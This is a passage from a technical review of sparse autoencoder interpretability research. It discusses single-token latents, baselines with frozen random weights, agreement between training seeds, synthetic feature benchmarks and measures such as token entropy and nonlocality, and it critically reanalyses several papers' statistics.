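SAEs for trained models also have many latents for single words. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They labelled the first 21 latents of one layer-8 SAE by hand. Nine responded to one token, such as "told" or "example", and five to a small group, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

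Their explanation starts from the same fact as the one for untrained models. They ran 38,000 prompts and compared the residual vector at each prompt's final token with the vectors the model produces for single tokens without context. Even in the last layer, a large share were closest to that token's own vector. Some short sequences are also over a million times more common in text than others, and the SAEs reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones. As the dictionaries grew, each latent responded to fewer tokens, which fits Heap and colleagues' suspicion that larger SAEs have more specific latents.

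Dooms and Wilhelm then gave the SAE a table with one learned vector per vocabulary item:

x̂ = Dz + c + Tₜ

Tₜ is the table's entry for the current token t. Because the table supplies the word, the latents only have to rebuild what the context adds. SAEs with the table reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, while using about 25% fewer active latents. In a blind rating of 20 latents per SAE, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, adding the table raised a TopK SAE's average from 1.7 to 3.0. The sample is small and Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary, but they suggest that the trained model's activations held more context than the ordinary SAE's latents had captured.

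In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a reason why sparsity favours single words even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose activations on reasoning text have two parts of about equal length. One is a cue such as the word "wait", with a value of 1 along a single direction. The other varies from text to text over 100 directions, with a value of about 0.1 along each. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 lowers every value by 0.2 and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8, while at most about 5% of the other part's squared length survives.

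They then took latents that seemed to detect reasoning because they fired much more strongly on worked solutions than on other text. In each of 22 setups, they inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. A latent can therefore seem to detect something abstract when two kinds of text are compared, yet depend mostly on a few words.

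Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) also blame the method in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. Ordinary SAEs treat each token as a separate sample, although the topic of a passage usually stays the same from one word to the next. Bhalla and colleagues added a loss term that encourages a fifth of the latents to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the resulting SAEs were clearly better than ordinary ones at identifying the subject of an exam question, and little or no worse at identifying parts of speech. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit from training SAEs on chunks of text in *Beyond Token Scale*. Both results suggest that the trained model represents topics and that the usual SAE training objective underweights them.

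How common single-token latents are depends heavily on the definition. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 364 single-token latents among the 294,912 in twelve SAEs for GPT-2 Small, 91% of them in the first layer. Looser thresholds gave 7,171. The strict definition requires one whole word to fill at least 60% of a latent's 20 strongest activations, and the second-strongest activation to be at least 30% below the strongest. The second condition would exclude the "trainers" latent, whose two strongest activations differ by half a percent. The strict count is therefore probably far too low for latents that respond equally to a word in every context.

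### Is passing words along a computation?

Heap and colleagues raise a defence of SAEs on untrained models. A random network arguably performs a basic computation, preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, and the SAE may be describing this correctly. The defence is right about what the activations contain, because the vector does identify the word "trainers" and a latent that fires on "trainers" accurately reflects this.

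Readable latents are much weaker evidence about the transformer than about its input text. An SAE trained on a table of 50,000 random token vectors, with no layers after it, would learn the same kind of latents. Those latents would reflect the text and the table, but nothing that attention and the MLPs do. An untrained network also hasn't learned to use a word's identity. In Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model, the next tokens that a latent promoted had no detectable relation to the text it fired on.

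A trained model does use some of these latents. Cho and colleagues removed single-token latents from the activations of five trained models and, for comparison, removed other latents of similar strength. Removing a single-token latent lowered the model's score for that token significantly more in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer. They had chosen latents whose decoder directions point along a word's embedding, which could produce part of this effect. But the effect remained significant in eight of nine further tests against latents with similarly aligned directions.

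## Dictionaries with parts frozen at random values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a trained language model in the usual way, except that they kept one set of the SAE's weights at, or close to, its random starting values. This limits what the SAE can learn, whereas using an untrained transformer removes what the language model learned. The researchers reasoned that an SAE's account of a model consists of its latents' directions and firing patterns, so an SAE that cannot learn these should score much worse than one that can.

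### What each baseline can still learn

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | Every decoder direction | The encoder and its thresholds |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Most of every decoder direction, which must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, its thresholds, and each decoder direction within that limit |
| Frozen Encoder | Every encoder row | The thresholds and the decoder directions |

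A Frozen Decoder SAE has fixed decoder directions, but it can still learn when each latent fires. Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and Arabic script adds (3, 0) to it. Two latents have the decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), neither of which points along the Arabic direction. Their encoder rows can still learn to give an activation of 2.5 on Arabic script and 0 on everything else. Together the latents then write 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2.5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (3, 0). An explainer would describe either latent perfectly, because both fire only on Arabic. But the SAE uses two latents where one would do, so at a fixed L0 it has fewer left for everything else and its reconstruction gets worse.

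An auto-interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, and a Frozen Decoder SAE can still learn this because its encoder is trained. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that, even in SAEs with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have the same decoder direction but unrelated activations, or perpendicular decoder directions but identical activations. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the opposite failure from the Frozen Decoder's, in which an SAE can learn a decoder direction that matches a feature, but the latent's encoder row almost never places it among the active latents.

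The Frozen Encoder is a harder test of readability. Each latent fires when the projection on a random direction exceeds a learned threshold. The 2023 comparison on Pythia-70M lacked a control like this, because Cunningham and colleagues cut their random projections at zero instead of at a threshold. With 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, a latent fires on about 0.2% of tokens on average, whether or not its encoder is frozen.

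### The scores at layer 12

Korznikov and colleagues used the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. Every dictionary was 32 times as wide as the stream, which gives 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text, and the baselines shared the full SAE's initialization, data order and settings. Most of the comparisons use JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens but averages k.

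The random weights come from either a uniform distribution over directions or a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations, which favours the directions in which the activations vary most. The main comparisons use whichever method worked better for each baseline, which was the covariance method for the Frozen Decoder and the uniform method for the other two. The Frozen Decoder's random directions therefore carry some information about the model, of the same kind that PCA uses.

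The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The probing columns give sparse probing accuracy with one latent and with five, and causal editing is the RAVEL test.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
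| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE), probing with one latent (0.69 and 0.72), and causal editing (0.73 and 0.72). However, the table shows that no single baseline achieves all three scores. The 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, which scores only 0.55 on causal editing, and the 0.73 comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scores only 0.66 on probing. The summary's comparison also omits explained variance, which falls from 0.85 to 0.57 for the Frozen Decoder.

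The interpretability figure, given as 0.88 in the main text, also comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 latents at random from each SAE, had GPT-4o-mini describe them, and had a second copy judge 50 activating and 50 silent passages for each. Guessing would score 0.5. The Frozen Encoder did much worse than the other baselines, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. A random direction with a sensible threshold is therefore interpretable fairly often, but far less often than a learned encoder row.

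Some of the readable latents look surprisingly abstract. One Soft-Frozen latent fires on words that express kindness and another on phrases about future deadlines, while a Frozen Encoder latent fires on the names of sports teams. These are among the best of the 200, so they don't show that such latents are typical. A random direction can pick out sports teams because the trained model already places similar tokens close together, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT.

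Korznikov and colleagues suggest that probing works on their baselines because a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match any given concept by chance. This explanation fits the Frozen Encoder best, since its firing patterns are random apart from the thresholds. It fits the Frozen Decoder poorly, because that baseline's encoder was trained on 500 million tokens. The Frozen Decoder also has a higher probing score than the Frozen Encoder.

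### Significance tests

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the full SAE's lead over each frozen variant was larger than chance variation between seeds would produce. They made 30 comparisons per measure, covering five frozen variants (counting both ways of drawing random weights), two SAE types and three sites. The full SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one latent, and in 20 on causal editing.

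Across probing and causal editing, the full SAE significantly beat the Soft-Frozen Decoder in only 2 of 12 comparisons, but it beat the other variants in 39 of 48. In these comparisons, the full SAE therefore performed about as well as the Soft-Frozen one and clearly better than SAEs with a fully frozen part.

Three seeds per SAE are also too few to establish that the full SAE and the Soft-Frozen Decoder perform equally well. Their probing scores varied between seeds with standard deviations of about 0.03, so a gap had to reach roughly 0.055 to be statistically significant. Chanin measured the noise in SAEBench's probing test by running it repeatedly on one public SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Two single runs with one latent have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, so it shows neither that the full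 SAE is better nor that the two are equal.

### Gaps measured from the floor

On Llama-3-8B, a JumpReLU Frozen Decoder with covariance-matched directions collapsed, which accidentally provides a useless SAE to compare the other scores against. Its explained variance was 0.000 and its probing accuracy was 0.500, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, 92% of the fully trained SAE's 0.527.

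The way RAVEL works probably explains this. The test takes a token such as "Paris", replaces some of its latent activations with those of "Tokyo", and decodes the result back into the residual stream. After a good edit, the model gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing almost never changes the intended fact and almost always preserves the others, so it scores about 0.5. A harmful edit can score below that, and one Frozen Encoder variant at layer 12 of Gemma got 0.400.

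On Llama, a trained JumpReLU SAE scored only 0.042 higher than a collapsed one. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.521, which is 86% of the way from the collapsed score to the trained one. The Frozen Encoder with uniform directions scored 0.498, or 31% of the way, and the Frozen Decoder with uniform directions scored 0.485, no better than the collapsed SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.512, and every baseline scored between 0.491 and 0.509. If a collapsed SAE would also score about 0.485 there, none of these SAEs can edit facts well at that layer, and their similar scores are little evidence of how good any of them is.

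The table repeats this calculation for layer 12 of Gemma, showing how much of the full SAE's gain over the floor each baseline keeps. This is a fairer comparison than the raw scores. The floor is 0 for explained variance and 0.5 for probing. For causal editing I use the 0.485 from Llama, so that column is only approximate.

| BatchTopK baseline at layer 12 | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
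|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 92% | 72% | 64% | 103% |
| Frozen Decoder | 67% | 87% | 85% | 29% |
| Frozen Encoder | 56% | 62% | 66% | 66% |

The Frozen Encoder keeps well over half of the full SAE's gain on every measure, even though its encoder rows are never trained. Someone who reported only the full SAE's score would credit the entire gain to learned features. No baseline, however, keeps nearly all of the gain on every measure.

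The Soft-Frozen Decoder had the strongest causal editing results of any baseline. It reached 0.78 at an L0 of 320, while the full SAE scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more. This may be partly because RAVEL trains a mask to choose which latents to swap. If the dictionary reconstructs activations well, the mask can combine many latents into a useful edit, even if no single latent represents the fact.

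### How random is a nearly frozen direction?

Korznikov and colleagues treat the Soft-Frozen Decoder as a nearly random dictionary and support this with a calculation. The decoder direction of each latent has to stay inside a spherical cap, meaning the set of directions whose cosine with the random start is at least 0.8. For one random start in n dimensions, the probability that a given feature direction f falls inside the cap is at most

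exp(−nτ²/2)

where τ is the lowest allowed cosine. With n = 2,304 and τ = 0.8, this is about 6 × 10⁻³²¹. Multiplying by the 73,728 latents gives at most 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶ for the chance that any of them could reach the feature. They conclude that the Soft-Frozen Decoder must do well by combining nearly fixed random directions through vanishingly small adjustments.

The bound is correct, but it only rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature. A latent can still learn a great deal about f while obeying the limit. Suppose r is the latent's random start, f is perpendicular to it, and both have length 1. Training can move the decoder direction to

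d = 0.8r + 0.6f

The latent has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and its cosine is exactly 0.8 with r and 0.6 with f. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the latent's cosine with the feature f is nearly 30 times what chance would typically give. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with f.

The random parts of several such latents can also partly cancel. If four latents with different random starts fire equally strongly, their sum has a length of 2.4 along f and about 1.6 in other directions, so its cosine with f is 0.83. An SAE with 32 latents per dimension has room for some of this duplication.

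The example shows what the limit allows, which may differ from what the latents do. But Korznikov and colleagues also varied the limit, and the results suggest that the small movements matter. The table also includes the Frozen Decoder with uniformly drawn directions, which cannot move, and the fully trained SAE.

| Lowest allowed cosine with the start | Largest turn | Highest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
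|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0° | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Letting each direction turn by at most 18 degrees closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the Frozen Decoder and the full SAE, and about three quarters of the gap in causal editing. If the directions were effectively random, such small turns should have made little difference.

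Korznikov and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the three middle rows. Explained variance drops as the limit tightens, while probing and causal editing scores change much less, so they argue that those two tests are too insensitive to show that an SAE has learned features. The evidence supports them on probing. The Frozen Decoder scores as well as any of the Soft-Frozen versions, so single-latent probing hardly responds to what the decoder learns. This is expected, because probing, like the auto-interpretability score, uses only the encoder's output.

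### Lazy training

The Soft-Frozen Decoder came from the observation that an SAE's decoder directions moved little early in training. Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160 and compared each decoder direction with its random start. After 5% of the training steps, most directions had barely moved, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, against 0.86 at the end. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and many directions had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starts. They suspected lazy training, in which a network fits its data while its weights stay close to where they started.

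If most of the gain in reconstruction needs only small changes to the directions, then forcing the directions to stay near their starting values should reduce reconstruction quality only slightly. This prediction largely holds. The Soft-Frozen Decoder loses about 0.07 in explained variance and reconstructs about as well as a fully trained ReLU SAE, an older design used in many earlier studies. An SAE can evidently reconstruct fairly well with directions that stay close to their random starting values, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that it has found the right directions.

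An SAE can keep learning directions after its loss levels off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. With much less data, reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B was already close to the 500-million level, and auto-interpretability scores were sometimes higher. But the share of a BatchTopK SAE's latents that strictly matched a latent in the 500-million SAE rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million, so the dictionary was still changing a great deal after most scores had settled.

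Experiments that compare seeds show the same delay. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between the decoder directions of different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, when compute is limited, reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between seeds is within 1.5% of the random level.

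Lazy training therefore seems to describe early SAE training well, and perhaps the whole run when the run is short. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, which is common for research SAEs but small compared with the billions that some groups use. Their training curve also shows that the movement is not vanishingly small, since a cosine of 0.8 means a turn of 37 degrees.

### How far two seeds agree

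Training two SAEs from different random weights is another way to check how much their directions depend on initialization. If both learn the same direction, it must come from the activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair the latents of two SAEs before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents,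 and two SAEs with about 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

A shared latent has almost certainly moved further than the Soft-Frozen limit allows. If one latent in each SAE has a cosine of a with the same feature, and the rest of each direction is unrelated, the cosine between the two latents is a². For this to reach 0.7, a has to be about 0.84, so each latent's cosine with its random start is at most about √(1 − 0.7) = 0.55. This makes 30% to 42% of the latents in these SAEs hard to explain by lazy training. However, Paulo and Belrose trained for longer (8 billion tokens for Pythia-160M) and found that agreement between seeds grows with training time.

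The other latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are not necessarily random. Two Soft-Frozen latents of the form 0.8r + 0.6f, with the same feature f but different starts r, would have a cosine of only 0.36, so they would count as unshared. Orphans are also often readable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its partner in the other SAE has a cosine of only 0.10 with it, and the partner's description scored 0.56. Shared latents tend to score higher, but each run misses some readable latents that another run finds.

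The share of latents without a counterpart falls slowly with more seeds. With nine SAEs for the same MLP, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and TopK SAEs with more active latents overlapped less across seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a definitive list of the model's features.

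*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. Latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but as a group they lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do. For example, if a model uses a plane, one SAE might cover it with two directions, and an SAE trained from another seed might cover it with the same two directions turned by 40 degrees. Both SAEs would have found the plane, but their choice of directions within it would depend partly on chance.

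### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody can check a dictionary against the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, placed at random in 100 dimensions. Each feature had its own probability of being active, and an average sample had about 20 active features. In the more realistic version, the probabilities ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, with a few features common and most rare. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

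They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine of more than 0.8 with it. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU 225 (7%), almost all of them common ones, although both explained 71% of the variance. When every feature was equally likely to be active, both SAEs explained 67% of the variance and recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The later version of the paper reports that three of the four SAE types it tested recovered between 7% and 9% of the features in the realistic setting, and that the fourth, TopK, recovered more.

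This is good evidence that explained variance can be high when a dictionary is mostly wrong. It is weaker evidence about SAEs on language models, because 100 dimensions are very few for 3,200 features. An ordinary SAE encoder would struggle here even with the correct dictionary. If each active feature has a strength of 1 and each encoder row points exactly along its feature's true direction, random overlap with the 20 active features adds noise with a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45. With a threshold of 1, the encoder would then detect about 10 of the 20 active features, together with about 40 inactive ones.

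The same estimate for 73,728 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active, gives noise of about 0.26. A threshold of 1 would catch about 80 active features and only 5 inactive ones. Nobody knows how many features Gemma has, so the true problem could be harder, but the toy test doesn't measure how well SAEs do on the version with 73,728 features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Its features can be correlated, and some form a hierarchy. For instance, a feature for golden retrievers could be active only when the feature for dogs is. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, compared with roughly 0.35 in Korznikov and colleagues' test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be similarly crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They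 recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect SAEs for real models to have fewer latents than there are true features.

Their SAEs recovered features imperfectly, but far better than you would expect from the 9% figure. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and computed the F1 score, which is high only if the latent fires on most occurrences of the feature and on little else. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the activations with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. The best SAE type was Matryoshka, which trains the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own and does the same for larger and larger groups. Its explained variance was poor, and the SAE type that explained the most variance recovered features poorly.

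Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. For each true feature, they found the closest decoder direction, then averaged the cosines. TopK did best, with 0.64 for 20 active latents and 0.83 for 100, while Matryoshka did worst, with 0.31 and 0.38. The two results need not conflict, because an average over true features includes those the dictionary has no room for, while an average over latents does not. In both studies, explained variance was a poor guide to which dictionary was closest to the true features.

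SynthSAEBench also helps explain why frozen SAEs do so well on probing. In Chanin's audit, the average cosine between matched latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across 35 trained SAEs, yet a 16-latent probe could detect a single feature with over 99% accuracy on almost all of them. A probe can succeed with latents that only roughly follow a feature, so two dictionaries of quite different quality can get the same probing score.

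### From a verdict on SAEs to a verdict on metrics

Korznikov and colleagues, like Heap and colleagues, narrowed their conclusion after the first version. In February 2026 they wrote that SAEs fail at their core task on the synthetic data and, in their current state, do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* for ICML, a machine learning conference, they conclude instead that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. They also limit the synthetic result to three of the four SAE types.

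The new conclusion is much easier to defend. A full SAE beats every frozen baseline on reconstruction, and it beats those with a completely frozen part on most of the other comparisons. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that SAEs learn nothing useful, but they are compatible with the claim that a score of 0.90 for interpretability or 0.72 for probing, reported alone, gives little information about what the SAE learned. Chanin also cites the frozen baselines as evidence of a problem with SAE benchmarks.

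Korznikov and colleagues also answer the objection that features might belong to groups of latents rather than single latents. They point out that researchers label and edit latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents work only in groups would undermine those uses. They add that even with five latents per probe, the best frozen baseline trails the full SAE by only 3% to 8%. The gap is larger when measured from 0.5, at 15% for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma.

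They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE type train all three frozen baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each metric separately instead of a single pass or fail. One SAE took about 12 hours to train on a data-center GPU, so the three baselines increase the GPU time for a comparison from about 12 hours to 48, and training everything with three seeds would take about 144 hours.

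## What equal scores prove, and which measures tell trained from untrained models

SAEs on untrained transformers, and SAEs with parts frozen at random values, can score almost as well as ordinary SAEs on trained models. It is tempting to conclude that the SAE method itself produces the interpretability. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The baseline contains nothing learned.
2. If the SAE had found learned structure, its score would be higher than the baseline's.
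3. The two scores are equal.
4. So the trained model's latents owe nothing to learning.

The logic is sound, so the conclusion is only as good as the three claims before it.

### Does the baseline contain nothing learned?

The step-0 model comes closest to using nothing learned from data, because none of its weights have been trained. But developers fit its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to a large body of text, so common words such as "trainers" get their own tokens. The SAE has also learned from 100 million tokens. A tie with a step-0 model is therefore evidence only about what the transformer's own training adds.

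The re-randomized model that keeps its trained embeddings is a weaker null model because its embeddings still contain learned similarities between words that people use in similar ways.

Korznikov and colleagues ran frozen dictionaries on trained transformers, so the activations contained everything the transformer had learned. A tie between a frozen SAE and a fully trained one shows that training the frozen part adds little to the score. It can't show that the transformer's learning was irrelevant, because both SAEs benefited from it.

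### Are the scores equal?

Among the smaller Pythia models, the trained model scored visibly higher than the untrained one. For the larger models the scores are close, but sampling error could hide a real difference. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE. Their printed examples for Pythia-6.9B suggest that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.012, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.017. A true gap of 0.03 at a single layer could easily go unnoticed. A large hidden gap is unlikely because the curves cover many layers, so "nearly equal" is a fair description for the larger models.

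### Two ways to earn the same score

Suppose the latents of a trained model score 0.85 on average, those of an untrained model score 0.82, and guessing scores 0.50. The trained model gains 0.35 over guessing and the untrained model gains 0.32, which is 91% as much. This does not show that 91% of the interpretability comes from the method and 9% from learning.

The invented numbers below produce exactly these averages from 100 latents per model.

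| Kind of latent | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on one word in any context | 80 latents, each scoring 0.90 | 50 latents, each scoring 0.90 |
| Depends on the context | None | 50 latents, each scoring 0.80 |
| No describable pattern | 20 latents, each scoring 0.50 | None |
| Average score | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Half of the trained model's latents have no counterpart in the untrained model. These latents account for 15 of the 35 points (43%) that the trained model's latents gain over guessing, although the gap between the two models' average scores is only 9% of that gain.

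The 91% would be the method's share only if learning added to the latents an untrained model already has, without replacing any. But a dictionary has a limited number of latents, so a latent that fires on a topic takes the place of one that fires on a word. Learning can therefore change most of a dictionary while barely changing its average score.

The percentage is still a fair description of the score. A score of 0.82 was possible without any learning, so most of the gap between 0.50 and 0.85 is not evidence of learning.

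### Would learning raise the score?

This is the weakest claim in the argument. An auto-interpretability score rises when a short description predicts where a latent fires, whether that description is "the word 'papers'" or something the model took a long time to learn. Learning may even lower the score, since latents that depend on distant context are harder to describe.

Two experiments on trained models show that auto-interpretability scores can miss large differences in what a dictionary is good for. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on weight size to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. This roughly doubled the success rate of steering (changing the model's behaviour by adding to a latent's activation) and increased the share of latents that reappeared across three random seeds, but the mean auto-interpretability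 score was essentially unchanged. The training method in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* greatly simplified the connections between latents before and after an MLP, while fuzzing scores stayed very close to those of ordinary SAEs. Both experiments changed the SAE and left the transformer alone, so they are indirect evidence about learning.

If learning doesn't necessarily raise the score, equal scores for trained and untrained models aren't evidence against learning. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that an SAE has found learned structure, and that a score of 0.85 is equally likely whether or not it has. After seeing that score, the researcher should still think the chance is 60%, because the score isn't evidence either way.

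Equal scores show that readable latents don't require a trained transformer, and that a high average score is not by itself evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. To support the stronger conclusion that the trained model's latents reflect nothing it learned, trained and untrained models would have to score equally on a measure known to respond to learning.

### Token distribution entropy

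Heap and colleagues proposed a simple measure of how many different tokens a latent responds to. They take the passages that activate the latent most strongly (the same ones the explainer reads), add up the latent's activation on each vocabulary item, and divide by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The token distribution entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With base-2 logarithms, a latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally on "weeks", "months" and "years" has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.6, and one that fires equally on 16 tokens has an entropy of 4.

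In the trained Pythia models, entropy rose with depth, so later latents were less tied to single tokens. In the randomized models, it tended to stay lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had consistently high entropy, because no token has a stable vector there and the latents fire on an arbitrary mixture of tokens. The trends over depth also held in Pythia-1B SAEs trained on only a million tokens, which suggests that entropy depends more on the transformer than on how well the SAE has been trained.

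Entropy alone can't separate learned structure from noise, since the control scores highest. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted each sampled latent's entropy against its fuzzing score for Pythia-6.9B:

- In the noise control, latents had high entropy and low scores, with no evident correlation between the two.
- In the randomized models, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description did.
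- In the trained model this relationship was weaker, and some latents had both high entropy and high scores.

Only the trained model had latents in that last group. They fire on many different words for a reason someone can state in a sentence, and an average score hides them. The evidence is scatter plots for one model, with no count of qualifying latents, so it shows that such latents exist but gives little indication of how common they are.

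Heap and colleagues warn that entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness, and one of their own examples shows why. A latent in layer 8 of the trained Pythia-6.9B fires on "Development" in "Economic Development". It depends on the preceding word, which would be unlikely in an untrained model, but nearly all its activation falls on one token. Even if only three quarters were on "Development" and the rest on "Authority", its entropy would be just 0.8. A latent for "the" in texts about machine learning would have an entropy of 0. A latent can therefore have low entropy in a model that has learned a good deal, or high entropy in a model that has learned nothing.

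### How far back a latent reaches

A measure from August 2026 looks at context directly. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, ask how much a latent's activation would change if one slightly altered the embedding of each earlier token. For a latent that fires at position T, the influence of position t is the squared length of the gradient:

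J(t) = ‖∂z(T) / ∂x(t)‖²

Each J(t) divided by the sum of all J(t) is that token's share of the influence, and the latent's nonlocality is the entropy of these shares in bits. If all the influence comes from the current token, nonlocality is 0. If it comes equally from 8 tokens, nonlocality is 3, and the maximum for the 128-token passages used is 7. Nonlocality is averaged over the 32 strongest activations of each latent.

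Unlike token distribution entropy, nonlocality would distinguish a latent that fires on "trainers" from one that fires on "Development" after "Economic". It also doesn't need a language model as a judge. In Gemma-2-2B, nonlocality rose with depth and levelled off around layers 13 to 16. Latents ranked similarly on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and Python code, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.92. Lin and colleagues paired context-dependent latents with token-driven ones, and the context-dependent latent had the higher nonlocality in 73% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

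They also compared it with two tests by Ma and colleagues for latents that seem to detect reasoning. Latents with a longer reach were less likely to fire when someone inserted a few associated tokens (a correlation of −0.46), as one would hope. But they were somewhat more likely to stop firing when someone paraphrased the text without changing its meaning (a correlation of 0.27). By Lin and colleagues' reasoning, an abstract latent should do this less often, so this second correlation seems to have the wrong sign.

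The rise in nonlocality with depth is weak evidence of learning. Every attention layer brings in information from other positions, whatever its weights, so nonlocality might grow with depth in an untrained transformer too. The latents' nonlocality broadly followed that of the whole residual vector, which fits this explanation. Running the same measurement on a step-0 model would show how much of the rise comes from the architecture.

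### Latents that come back under another seed

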